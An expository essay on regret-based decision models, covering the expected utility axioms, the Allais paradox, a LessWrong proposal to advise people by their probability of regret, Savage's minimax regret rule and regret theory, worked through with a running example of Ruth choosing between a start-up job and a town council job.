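# Regret-based models of partially rational agents whose utility functions are unknown

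## Regret, utility and the partially rational agent

Regret-based models of choice describe decision-making mathematically, based on what people wish in retrospect they had done. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each built their own, largely because the standard theory of rational choice starts with a numerical statement of what a person wants. Nobody has such a statement for real people, not even the people themselves. Regret might be a usable substitute, because many people who can't rank the outcomes open to them are still certain that they should have taken the other job.

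Ruth has two job offers. One is from a start-up that will either thrive or fold within two years, and she gives it a 70% chance of thriving. The other is from the town council, which will certainly still be there. What will she do, what does she actually want, and what should a friend tell her?

### What a utility function is

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A fully rational agent maximises expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total. The numbers are derived from her preferences and do not measure pleasure. Frank Ramsey suggested a procedure for deriving them in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)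 explains the procedure using holiday destinations as an example.

We can give Ruth's start-up a utility of 0 if it folds and 100 if it thrives, then ask her what chance of success would leave her indifferent between the start-up and the council job. If she answers 60%, the council job has a utility of 60. Since she actually puts the chances at 70%, the start-up has an expected utility of 70, and she ought to take it. The ends of the scale are arbitrary (1 and 5 would do as well as 0 and 100), so only the relative distances between utilities matter, and we can't compare Ruth's 60 with her neighbour's.

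All this assumes that her answers fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a function of this sort exists if and only if a person's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
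- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when she mixes each of them, in the same proportions, with the same third prospect.

(Independence is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a separate rule on which adding a third job to the menu should not change how Ruth ranks the first two.)

### How people break the conditions

Suppose a museum makes Ruth a third offer. She prefers the start-up to the council because it is more exciting, the museum to the start-up because its hours are better, and the council to the museum because its pension is better. If she would pay £50 for each swap, three swaps bring her back to the council £150 poorer, and her preferences give her no reason to stop there. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give each job a higher number than the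 one before, all the way round the circle.

Violations of completeness are less obvious. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, gives the example of choosing between losing one's hearing and losing the ability to walk. Many people have no clear preference even after long thought. They aren't exactly indifferent either, because if they were, an extra £10 on one side would settle the matter, and it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called completeness a "very dubious" idealisation. Some economists preserve it by defining preference as whatever a person chooses. Ruth must choose something, so completeness then holds automatically, but her preferences can no longer explain her choices.

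The best-known problem is with the independence axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais compared two pairs of gambles. In one version, people choose between a certain $2,400 and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. When offered a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. The second pair is the first with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, which under independence should not affect the choice. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that 17 of their 29 subjects violated independence in this way.

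The reason people give is that it would be awful to go home with nothing when they could have taken $2,400. They are anticipating regret. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell explored the possibility that expected utility theory only seems to fail in such cases because money alone is an incomplete description of the outcome. If the description includes regret, the choices may be consistent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar allowance for people who care about risk or fairness.

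But a theorist with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes can fit a utility function to almost any behaviour. In experiments, people judge an act that leaves 600 of 1,000 endangered people alive more favourably when they hear of "600 survivors" than when they hear of "400 deaths". Most of these subjects would deny having a basic preference about wording, though a theorist could attribute one to them. And some lapses aren't odd preferences at all. People go to the shop for soap and forget to buy it. They fail to name the prime factors of 82,717 (181 and 457) within ten seconds, even when offered £100, although the answer follows from arithmetic they already know. Ruth may simply not think of asking the council to hold its offer for a month.

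Ruth is a partially rational agent because her choices respond to her beliefs and aims but do not consistently maximise any utility function. Whether this is a defect is a separate question. The LessWrong post *From Coulda and Woulda to Shoulda*, an informal proposal for advising such people, treats it as a misfortune from which they need rescuing. One reader replied that nobody is obliged to satisfy the four conditions.

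We can describe Ruth without a utility function by using her choice distribution, P(a | b, s), which gives the probability that she takes each available action a, given her beliefs b and the state s she perceives. The probability that she chooses the start-up might be 80% after lunch with the founders and 35% after her father has rung about pensions. The LessWrong post assumes nothing else about her.

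### Predicting, inferring and advising

Ruth's landlord wants to predict whether she is about to move out, and for that he needs only her choice distribution. If Ruth tends to give in to whoever spoke to her last, finding out who is ringing her tonight will help him more than studying her values.

Ruth's sister wants to know what Ruth really wants. She sees the same behaviour, but she can't tell how much of it is wanting and how much is giving in without assuming something about how Ruth's wants turn into choices. A friend who means to advise Ruth also needs a standard for judging which choice is better for her and, ideally, a look at the start-up's accounts.

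People often confuse these tasks. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), a machine learning paper, draws a useful distinction between policies that imitate behaviour and "normative" models, which specify optimal behaviour, for instance with respect to a utility function. A program that imitated Ruth perfectly would also copy her mistakes, so it would be very useful to the landlord but of little use to the friend.

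Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms for choice under uncertainty, once violated the theory himself. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais presented his gambles to Savage, who chose in a way the theory forbids. The theory had failed to predict his choice, but after thinking it over, Savage decided that the choice had been a mistake, much like a slip in logic, and kept the theory as a guide to what he ought to choose.

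In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested experienced business executives and then gave them arguments for and against the principles they had broken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of such studies, the executives often corrected intransitive choices but were much more inclined to stand by choices of Allais's kind. An adviser who simply tells people to obey the four conditions will therefore sometimes give advice that they reject even after considering the arguments for it.

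### Four meanings of regret

Felt regret is the emotion of wishing one had chosen otherwise.

Utility regret is the utility of the best action in the state that obtained, minus the utility of the action taken. If u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, and Ruth took action r, her utility regret is

max over a of u(a, s) − u(r, s).

If she joins the start-up and it folds, her utility regret is 60 − 0 = 60. If she joins the council and the start-up thrives, her utility regret is 100 − 60 = 40. She can have positive regret even when she chose well. By her own numbers, the start-up was the right choice, but it had a 30% chance of leaving her with a utility regret of 60.

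Learning regret applies to repeated choices, and is the total utility of the best single fixed action minus the total utility obtained. Suppose Ruth, a contractor, chooses between the same two clients every year for ten years. The steady client always yields a utility of 60, while the risky one yields 100 in seven of the years and 0 in the other three. Always choosing the risky client would have given her 700, and always choosing the steady one 600. If she takes the risk in six years and it succeeds in four of them, she ends with 640 and a learning regret of 60. If she had taken the risk every year, her learning regret would have been zero, despite a utility regret of 60 in each of the three bad years. Computer scientists call an agent whose average learning regret per round tends to zero a no-regret learner, which is misleading if regret is understood as an emotion.

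The LessWrong post is based on choice reversal, which means that a person would choose differently if told what followed from the choice. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, quoted by the economist Peter Hammond, has suggested a similar test, in which behaviour is irrational for a person if, once exposed to the analysis of her choices, she would have liked to change her decision. Because Gilboa's test depends on her seeing the reasoning rather than the result, a sensible gamble that went wrong could easily pass it and still lead to choice reversal.

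Apart from learning regret, which needs a run of choices, all of these apply to Ruth's single decision, and they can come apart:

| What happens | Felt regret | Utility regret | Choice reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She joins the start-up and it folds. She made good friends there, and would go again even if told how it ends. | No | 60 | No |
| She joins the council. The start-up thrives abroad under a new name and she never hears of it. Had she known, she would have gone. | No | 40 | Yes |
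| She joins the council and the start-up folds. She is bored, and wishes every Monday that she had gone, but told of the collapse in advance she would still pick the council. | Yes | 0 | No |
| She joins the start-up, it thrives, and she grows to love it. Shown the eighty-hour weeks beforehand, she would have refused. | No | 0 | Yes |

The second row is an example of a situation that Bonanno studies formally in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*. After acting, a person may not learn which state obtained, and may know only the outcome of her action. Utility regret can then exist without anyone being in a position to feel it.

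The numbers in the first row don't fit Ruth's choice. A failed start-up scores 60 points below the council, but Ruth would join the start-up even if she were told it would fail. She may be being stubborn, or the 60 may have been wrong from the start.

### The missing function

Utility regret would be the obvious column for her friend to go by if anyone knew u, which appears twice in the formula. It has a definite size and compares what she got with the best she could have had. Learning regret also requires u, ten times over in the contractor's case. Regret was supposed to make up for not having the utility function, but measuring either kind of regret requires that function.

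In a comment on the LessWrong post, its author also finds this circularity in Peter Railton's moral realism and in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The author summarises both as doing what one's ideal adviser would recommend. But an ideal adviser must have perfect instrumental rationality, which is usually defined as maximising utility or minimising regret. So the theorist must already have the theory of value that the adviser was meant to provide.

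Partial knowledge helps a little. If Ruth's only failing is that her preferences are incomplete, a set of utility functions may represent her where a single one can't. Suppose no one can establish more than that the council job's utility is between 40 and 80. Her utility regret for turning down a start-up that thrives is then between 20 and 60. But the start-up's expected utility of 70 falls inside the council job's range, so the friend still can't tell her which job to take.

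Felt regret and choice reversal are both defined without u. The LessWrong post sets felt regret aside on the grounds that nobody has a causal model connecting the emotion to people's decisions and their outcomes. Choice reversal needs only Ruth's choice distribution before and after someone tells her what happened, which seems to break the circle. But a reversal has no size, so wishing she had chosen the other sandwich counts the same as wishing she had chosen the other career. Using choice reversal also assumes that Ruth's informed choice outranks her uninformed one, which is an assumption about value, though a much smaller one than a whole utility function.

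Five approaches try to address the gap. The LessWrong post proposes that people minimise the probability of reaching an outcome they would have chosen differently to avoid. A much older tradition keeps the utility function and measures regret in its units; Savage's rule, for example, picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret and would send Ruth to the council. Another approach predicts choices directly from what people believe and perceive, without modelling what they want. Some computer scientists observe an agent whose regret shrinks as it learns and infer what it is learning to obtain. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, ask people to compare two stretches of behaviour and interpret the answers as judgements of how far each stretch fell short of the best possible decisions.

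Regret-based models face three disputes. In *Normative assumptions*, Stuart Armstrong argues that we cannot use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and he considers regret as an extra assumption that might let us do so. People also disagree about how far to trust judgements made in hindsight. And even if a person at fifty remembers and reasons perfectly, it isn't obvious that she has any authority over her thirty-year-old self.

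## Advising people by their probability of regret

Ruth's friend wants to tell her which job to take but has no way to learn her utility function. The LessWrong post, published in June 2014 by an author the site no longer names, describes how he might advise her without it. He only needs to predict what she would do in any given situation, then look for the choice she is least likely to regret. He doesn't have to assume that her wants are consistent or that any utility function could represent them.

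The author concentrates on bad outcomes because people recognise them more easily than good ones. There are far more ways for the world to be bad than good, so it takes less information to tell that something has gone wrong.

### A game against Nature

The author models a life as a game between a person and Nature. The person acts, Nature determines what happens next, and they continue taking turns up to a planning horizon H, which might be five years away. Economists have long described decisions this way, and Sugden (1991) uses "games against nature" as a familiar name for individual decision-making.

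The possible sequences of moves form a tree. It starts tonight, with both offers in front of Ruth. It branches wherever she or Nature could make more than one move, and each end point represents one complete way the five years could go.

The probabilities of the branches for Ruth's moves come from her choice distribution, P(a | b, s), given what she would believe and perceive at that point. The probabilities of the branches for Nature's moves come from how the world works. The probabilities of all the branches leaving a point add up to 1, and the probability of an end point is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Suppose that once Ruth has joined the start-up, it has a 60% chance of thriving, she then has a 50% chance of asking for a promotion, and her boss has a 20% chance of agreeing. The end point where all three happen has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06.

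Five years at a start-up would change what Ruth believes and perhaps what she cares about, so her choice distribution at each point has to reflect everything that has happened to her by then. To work out which end points she would regret, the author also wants a model of her mind that the adviser can move from one time and place to another with its memories intact.

### Two tests for regret

The author's guiding idea is to imagine people going back in time to advise their earlier selves. This idea yields two tests, and the friend marks an end point as regretted if it fails either one.

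In what we can call the told-in-advance test, he takes the model of Ruth as she is tonight, adds the knowledge of how everything turned out, and reruns her decision. In the asked-afterwards test, he takes the model of Ruth as she would be at the end point, puts her back in tonight's situation, and sees what she would do. In both tests, he marks the end point if her most likely action differs from the one she took.

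The tests agree if five years change only what Ruth knows, but they can disagree if her values change too. Suppose she joins the start-up, it thrives, and she grows to love a job whose eighty-hour weeks would have put her off had she been told about them. This end point fails the told-in-advance test but passes the asked-afterwards test. Or suppose she joins the council and the start-up folds. If Ruth were told this tonight, she would still take the council job. But five years of planning committees might leave her so restless that, if she could go back, she would choose the start-up for the two exciting years before the money ran out. That end point passes the told-in-advance test but fails the asked-afterwards test.

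The told-in-advance test resembles a procedure that Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in a comment on another LessWrong post, *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*. In his example, someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of his decision-making predicts that he will drink it. If we could separate what he values from what he believes, we could replace his false beliefs with true ones, run the model again, and find that he wants water.

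It is difficult to separate a person's knowledge from her values. The regret proposal specifies only that the adviser transfers the relevant beliefs and knowledge into the model of the earlier mind. That is easy enough for a fact like "the start-up folds in March". It is less clear what the friend should transfer when the fact is that Ruth will come to love working eighty hours a week. He could give her the bare sentence, which she might not believe, or a vivid sense of what that love is like, which may change her values as well as her knowledge.

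Yudkowsky also gives a reason not to rely on the asked-afterwards test alone. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that prediction to count as a reason for giving him any. The proposal can handle this case because the author marks an end point as a regret if it fails either test, and most people would refuse heroin if told in advance that they would become addicts. But the same rule also marks as regrets some changes that people would come to welcome, such as Ruth's happy years at the start-up.

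### Ruth's two jobs

The regret probability of an action is the total probability of the marked end points that it can lead to. If m(z) is 1 when end point z is marked and 0 when it isn't, then

R(a) = sum over all end points z within H of P(z | a) × m(z).

The friend advises the action with the smallest R(a). As a procedure:

```
for each action a that Ruth could take tonight:
    R[a] = 0
    for each path from a to an end point z within H:
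        p = product of the branch probabilities after a
        told  = likeliest choice of Ruth tonight, if she knew z
        asked = likeliest choice of Ruth at z, if put back in tonight
        if told != a or asked != a:
            R[a] = R[a] + p
advise the action with the smallest R[a]
```

In this version, the friend checks only the choice Ruth is making tonight. The author's version also has the friend check the choices she makes later on the path, which causes problems over long horizons.

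Ruth gives the start-up a 70% chance of thriving, but her friend has seen its accounts and puts the chance at 60%. The tree uses his figure because Nature's moves depend on the real odds rather than Ruth's hopes. For simplicity, suppose her values don't change and she eventually learns everything, including how the start-up did if she didn't join it. She would take the start-up job if she knew the start-up would thrive, and the council job if she knew it would fold.

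| Ruth takes | The start-up | Probability | Told this, she would take | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | thrives | 0.6 | Start-up | No |
| Start-up | folds | 0.4 | Council | Yes |
| Council | thrives | 0.6 | Start-up | Yes |
| Council | folds | 0.4 | Council | No |

The regret probability is 0.4 for the start-up and 0.6 for the council, so the friend advises the start-up. (If Ruth would never hear how the start-up did without her, the last two rows become more complicated.)

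With full knowledge and stable values, R(a) reduces to 1 minus the probability that Ruth would choose a if she knew everything. The friend is therefore recommending the job most likely to be the right one, without considering how right or wrong it would be. Ruth said earlier that she would need a 60% chance of success to consider the start-up as good as the council. If the accounts had implied a 55% chance, her probability of regret would have been 0.45 for the start-up and 0.55 for the council, and her friend would still have recommended the start-up, even though its chance of success was below her threshold.

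His advice can also change when another option appears, even if he doesn't recommend the new option. Suppose a rival start-up makes Ruth an offer. There is now a 25% chance that, knowing everything, she would pick the original start-up, a 35% chance that she would pick the rival, and a 40% chance that both fold and she would pick the council. The regret probabilities are 0.75 for the original start-up, 0.65 for the rival and 0.6 for the council. Nothing about the council or the original start-up has changed, but the friend now recommends the council because the two start-ups divide the 60% chance that she would pick a start-up.

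### The case for doing without a theory of value

The best argument for the proposal is that the friend can rank Ruth's options without a theory of what is good for her. The author hopes this avoids the circularity in ideal-adviser theories such as Peter Railton's, which need a theory of value to say what ideal reasoning is. Loeb (1995) quotes Railton's requirement that the adviser be "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Ruth's friend, by contrast, gives her the facts and lets her reason as she normally does.

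The objection to Railton is only partly convincing. If a man goes to the shop for soap and comes home without it, we can tell that he has had a lapse of instrumental rationality without knowing his utility function. The circularity becomes serious when someone has to trade off conflicting aims, as Ruth does with excitement and security, and those are the cases in which people want advice.

A drawback of the author's alternative is that Ruth will still make the same kinds of mistake when she has all the facts. If she responds differently to "600 survivors" and "400 deaths", her friend could get different marks for the same end point by describing it differently. The author cannot say that she chose badly, because her informed choice is the standard.

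On the other hand, the method still works when Ruth's preferences are incomplete or cyclic. Regret probabilities are numbers, so ranking her options by them always gives a complete and transitive order.

The author ended the post by asking whether anyone had published similar ideas. Economists had studied regret for decades, and Battigalli (2026) traces their work to two 1982 papers, one by David Bell and the other by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. But this work starts from numerical values for outcomes, which the author was trying to avoid. When a reader mentioned the statistical methods for minimising learning regret, the author replied that he knew of them but that his aim was a thought experiment about building an "oracle" (a source of advice) that didn't depend on a theory of value.

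The same reader thought the idea could be useful as a psychological trick against hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. For example, someone tempted to put off a tax return could ask herself what she will think of that decision in April. The author readily agreed that this might work, but called any such usefulness "completely coincidental".

### Regret probabilities of 0 and 1

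If an agent's regret probability is 1 however far ahead we look, the author concludes that the agent is utterly irrational, because there is no possible world in which it would stand by its choices. The likely cause is a circular preference or some other internal contradiction. When the museum made its offer, for example, Ruth's preferences among the three jobs were circular, so whichever job she took, she would want to go back and choose a different one. The author advises such an agent to find and remove the contradiction.

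According to the author, an agent with a regret probability of 0 is either God or a "completely unreflective idiot". God already knows everything, so no later discovery could change his mind, while the idiot never changes his mind, whatever he discovers. Everyone in between counts as partially rational, and the author thinks the method would work for any such agent, human or not. When a reader asked what use regret would be to an optimal superintelligence, the author replied that it would be no use, because the construction was only for suboptimal agents.

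These diagnoses are less reliable than they look, because a high regret probability may only show that the world is hard to predict. Suppose a lottery has a million numbers and Ruth has a free ticket. Whichever number she chooses, there is a 99.9999% chance that she would have chosen differently had she known the winning number. Her regret probability is almost 1, even though there is nothing wrong with her. Interfluidity's *Rational regret* makes a similar point with a parable in which everyone chooses rationally between a safe career and an unlikely shot at a dream, and 90% end up poor and full of regret.

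A low probability of regret isn't necessarily good either. Ruth might have an uncle who would make all of his choices again, whatever anyone told him about the consequences. His regret probability is 0, but he could still be bankrupt. So we can't use regret probabilities to judge which of two people is doing better, and Ruth's friend hasn't necessarily helped her if he lowers hers by making her more stubborn.

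### Looking further ahead

The author expects the advice to improve as H increases. A longer tree includes more of the circumstances and moods that Ruth might live through, and her conflicting motives might become consistent if she has enough time to reflect. This is a hope, and the author admits having no proof that the regret probability converges as H goes to infinity, "not even to 1.0!"

Whether it converges depends on which paths the friend counts. The author's definition covers paths that arrive at a regretted end point "at or before" H, and we could read that phrase in two ways.

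Suppose he counts only the regrets that Ruth has at H itself. People often regret something for a while and then stop. *Avoiding regrets* (Pruss, 2023) gives Clare Pruss's example of volunteering for something onerous, expecting to regret it at the time and be glad of it afterwards. That regret would count against volunteering if H were one afternoon away, but not if H were a month away. Regrets might also recur. If Ruth were glad of her choice every spring and sorry every autumn, her probability of regret would rise and fall forever as H increased, so it would have no limit.

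Alternatively, he could count a path as regretted if Ruth has wanted her choice back at any time up to H. The regret probability then converges as H grows, provided that her choice distribution and the rules for marking paths stay the same. This is because extending the horizon can add regretted paths but can't remove any, so the probability never falls, and it can't exceed 1.

Counting passing regrets gives some strange results. In the Cable Guy puzzle, which Pruss also discusses, an installer is equally likely to arrive at any moment between eight and four, and you have to bet on the morning or the afternoon. If you bet on the morning, there will be some time just after eight when he hasn't arrived and the afternoon has become the better bet, so you are certain to wish, at least briefly, that you had bet the other way. If you bet on the afternoon, you will wish this only if he comes in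 the morning. The regret probabilities are 1 for the morning and 0.5 for the afternoon, although each bet wins half the time. Clare Pruss suggests that we avoid final regrets and put up with temporary ones, which would make the two bets equal again but would also bring back the problem of regrets that come and go.

Long horizons cause another problem, because the author counts regrets about any choice on the path, not only the one Ruth is making tonight. Suppose she also makes one small decision a day, and each has an independent 1% chance of being one she would later regret. Over a year, the chance of at least one such decision is 97%. Including these decisions with the choice of job raises her probability of regret to about 0.985 for the start-up and 0.990 for the council. The start-up's is still lower, but the friend would need an extraordinarily accurate model of Ruth to detect the difference.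 He would do better to consider only tonight's choice, as the procedure above does.

### What the friend would still have to settle

The author assumes that people take their most likely action, but also weights each path by the probability of every action on it. These assumptions give different answers. Ruth's probability of regret is 0.4 if she chooses the start-up and 0.6 if she chooses the other job. After lunch with the founders, before anyone advises her, she has an 80% chance of choosing the start-up. Weighting by probability gives an overall regret probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, while assuming she takes her most likely action gives 0.4. After her father's call about pensions, her chance of choosing the start-up is 35%, and the figures are 0.53 and 0.6. The difference affects the friend's predictions of everything Ruth does afterwards, but not his comparison of the two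 jobs tonight, because he works out R for each job separately.

The tests for regret also depend only on her most likely action. Oddly, this means they would miss news that cut her chance of choosing the start-up from 95% to 55%, but detect news that cut it from 51% to 49%.

The author's wording is also ambiguous. The friend marks an end point if Ruth's most likely action changes when she learns the outcome. Read literally, this compares what she would do if she knew the outcome with what she would most likely have done otherwise, whether or not she did it on this path. Suppose the start-up was her most likely choice tonight, but on this path she takes the council job and the start-up folds. If she had known this, she would have chosen the council job, so her most likely action has changed. The friend must then mark the end point, even though she is already in the job she would have chosen.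 On this reading both jobs have a regret probability of 0.4, and the friend has no advice to give. He must instead compare what she would do if she knew the outcome with what she actually did, as in the table.

For the predictor, the author supposes a computer powerful enough to simulate Ruth's life forward from any point, and leaves open how anyone might build a usable approximation. Even with such a computer, the friend would have to include himself in the tree, because if Ruth is going to ask him again next year, what she does then will depend on what he says.

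The proposal has a more serious problem with actions meant to gain information. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* includes a standard objection to the idea that what is good for us is whatever we would want if we were fully informed. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up.

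Ruth could ask the council to hold its offer for a month. Suppose that by then she would know for certain whether the start-up was going to thrive, and that the only drawback is the delay. If she knew tonight that the start-up would thrive, she would accept its offer immediately, and if she knew it would fold, she would accept the council's. She wouldn't wait in either case, so her friend marks every end point that follows from waiting and gives waiting a regret probability of 1. Waiting therefore ranks as the worst of her three options, although it is the only one that guarantees her the right job.

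He could try to fix this by asking only whether Ruth would want a different job, ignoring how she got the one she has. The regret probability of waiting then falls to 0. But it would also be 0 if she had to wait ten years, because he would no longer be counting the delay. To treat a month's delay as minor and a ten-year delay as serious, he has to know how much each matters to her.

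## Measuring regret in units of utility

Ruth's friend couldn't tell a short delay from a ruinous one because he was only counting regrets. Most economists who write about regret instead start with a utility for each outcome, which lets them measure how large each regret is.

Suppose Ruth's brother Tom is choosing between two jobs. The risky one has a 60% chance of success, which would be worth 10 to him, and a 40% chance of failure, which would cost him his savings and be worth −100. The steady job is worth 0 whatever happens. Tom will hear how the risky job turned out even if he doesn't take it.

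If he takes the risky job, there is a 40% chance that he will regret it. If he takes the steady job, the chance is 60%. A friend who considers only the probability of regret will therefore recommend the risky job. A friend who also considers the size of each regret, 100 units of utility for the risky job and 10 for the steady one, will recommend the steady job, because its expected utility regret is 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the risky job.

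### Counting against measuring

Minimising expected utility regret is the same thing as maximising expected utility. If we average Tom's utility regret over the states, we get

expected regret of a job = expected utility of always having the better job − expected utility of that job.

The first term on the right is the same for both jobs. If Tom could always have the better job, he would get 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 6. The risky job has an expected utility of −34 and the steady job has 0, so subtracting these from 6 gives expected regrets of 40 and 6. A friend who knows enough to calculate expected regret could just as well compare expected utilities.

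Measuring regret in units of utility does correct one piece of bad advice. When the start-up's accounts implied a 55% chance of success, a friend who counted regrets would have sent Ruth there, even though she had said she needed 60%. Her expected utility regret would be 0.45 × 60 = 27 at the start-up and 0.55 × 40 = 22 at the council, so a friend who measured regret would send her to the council.

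Counting has the advantage of needing very little information. Tom's friend has to know only which job is better in each state, and he gets the same 0.4 and 0.6 whether failure is worth −100 or −1. Ignoring that difference is a serious fault when Tom's savings are at stake, but counting is clearly attractive if nobody can say how bad failure would be.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, give a practical reason for wanting the sizes anyway. They design software that recommends products to customers whose preferences are only partly known, so it will sometimes recommend something that isn't the best. A ranking alone may show that a customer might prefer another product, but not whether she would be slightly or badly disappointed with the recommended one, so the software can't determine whether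 to keep asking questions.

Counting can take account of size if we count how often each option meets an uncertain target. Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi restated expected utility as the chance of meeting such a target. Suppose Tom doesn't yet know how much he will need from a job. Success in the risky job will certainly be enough, and failure certainly won't be. The steady job has a 10 in 11 chance of being enough, or about 91%, while the risky job has a 60% chance, so he should take the steady job.

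The ten in eleven is the steady job's utility on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1, since its original utility of 0 is 100 points above failure in the 110-point range from −100 to 10. As long as the target doesn't depend on how the risky job turns out, a job's chance of meeting it equals the job's expected utility on this scale. To find the ten in eleven, the friend would in practice ask Tom the lowest chance of success he would accept in exchange for the steady job, which is the same question von Neumann and Morgenstern would have asked him.

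### Savage's rule

In 1951 Savage proposed a way of using regret when people can't put probabilities on what might happen. They find the largest utility regret each action could lead to, then take the action for which this is smallest. Economists call this minimax regret. Bonanno illustrates it with three actions and three states. The table below gives the utility of each action in each state, with the utility regret in brackets.

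| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 (0) | 10 (20) | 2 (5) | 20 |
| a2 | 1 (9) | 30 (0) | 1 (6) | 9 |
| a3 | 4 (6) | 18 (12) | 7 (0) | 12 |

The highest utility available in state 2 is 30, so a1, which yields 10, has a regret of 20 there. The largest regrets for a1, a2 and a3 are 20, 9 and 12, so Savage's rule, which minimizes the largest regret, selects a2. Counting the states in which each action causes regret doesn't distinguish between the actions, because each is best in exactly one of the three states. If the states were equally likely, each action would have a regret probability of two-thirds.

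Savage made his proposal in a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. In Bonanno's table that action is a3, which never yields less than 4. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that Savage objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst states. Maximin rejects a2 because it might yield 1, without considering how much better another action would have done in the same state. Dominitz and Manski like Savage's rule because an action's largest regret measures how far it could fall short of the best choice. They also point out that decision theory doesn't show that any of the usual rules is the most intelligent.

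Savage's rule can be a terrible guide for people who know the odds. Suppose state 2 has a 1% chance and the others are equally likely. Someone who takes a2 will nearly always get a utility of 1, and her expected utility is about 1.3, compared with 6.0 for a1. The rule still selects a2 because the largest regrets haven't changed. It also selects the council for Ruth, where her largest regret is 40 compared with 60 for the start-up, even if the start-up has a 95% chance of thriving.

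Adding an action that the rule does not select can also change the rule's advice. Let a4 yield 0 in states 1 and 2 and 15 in state 3. Its largest regret is 30, so the rule does not select it. But a4 raises the best possible result in state 3 from 7 to 15, which raises a2's regret there from 6 to 14 and a3's from 0 to 8. The largest regret is now 14 for a2 and 12 for a3, so the rule selects a3.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Boutilier and colleagues list it among the standard complaints about the rule. Whether the violation is a mistake depends on what we think regret is. If missing out on the 15 will make Ruth miserable, then a4 does make a2 worse for her. If regret is only the distance from the best available result, it is hard to see why a4 should matter to someone choosing between a2 and a3.

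### Regret theory

Regret theory, which uses both the sizes of regrets and their probabilities, began as an account of how people actually choose. Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, introduced it in separate papers in 1982, and Peter Fishburn developed closely related mathematics the same year. According to the theory, people anticipate feeling regret or its opposite, rejoicing, and take both into account when they choose. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, for example, the decision-maker will accept a lower financial return to avoid regret.

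Walls, Howes and Lewis, in *Regret Theory Predicts Decoy Effects in Risky and Multi-attribute Choice*, write the utility of getting x while missing out on y as

M(x, y) = C(x) + R(C(x) − C(y)).

C(x) is the "choiceless" utility of x, meaning what it would be worth to someone who had no alternative. R adjusts this down for regret or up for rejoicing. To compare actions a and b, the person works out M for each action in each state, weights the results by the probabilities of the states and takes the action with the higher total. If we collect the terms, she prefers a to b when

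sum over states s of p(s) × Q(C(a, s) − C(b, s)) > 0, where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

Here C(a, s) is the choiceless utility of what a yields in state s, and Q(d) is the weight the agent gives to a difference of d. If R is proportional to the difference, then so is Q, and she maximizes expected utility. The two theories can predict different choices when regret grows faster than the difference in utility.

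Allais-style gambles with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500 illustrate this. Suppose for simplicity that choiceless utility equals dollars, that regret is the square of the shortfall, and that the agent never rejoices. Then Q(d) is d + d² when a does better by d, and −(d + d²) when a does worse by d.

In the first pair, taking the certain $2,400 leaves her $100 worse off than the gamble on 33 tickets out of a hundred and $2,400 better off on one. The sum is −0.33 × 10,100 + 0.01 × 5,762,400, or about +54,300, so she takes the certain money, although the gamble pays $9 more on average. The regret attached to the one ticket is large enough to outweigh the regret attached to the 33.

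In the second pair she chooses between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. If separate draws decide the two gambles, there is an 11% chance that both pay, 23% that only the first pays, and 22% that only the second pays. Missing out on $2,500 hurts more than missing out on $2,400, and this time the sum is about −50,300. She takes the chance of $2,500, as many people do when offered this pair.

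Now suppose that a single draw decides both gambles in the second pair, and that the tickets that pay $2,500 under one pay $2,400 under the other. The 34% chance of $2,400 again leaves her $100 worse off on 33 tickets and $2,400 better off on one. The sum is again +54,300, so she should choose the 34% chance, and the violation disappears. Under expected utility theory, her choice should be the same with one draw or two, so an experimenter can test regret theory by varying whether the gambles share a draw.

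Walls and colleagues fitted regret theory to the monetary gambles that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, excluding those with several stages. With a single set of parameters, they reproduced the most common choice in every problem. They had tried two forms of R, one with regret but no rejoicing and one with rejoicing but no regret, and kept whichever fitted better, so the result shows that regret theory can fit these choices, not that it predicted them.

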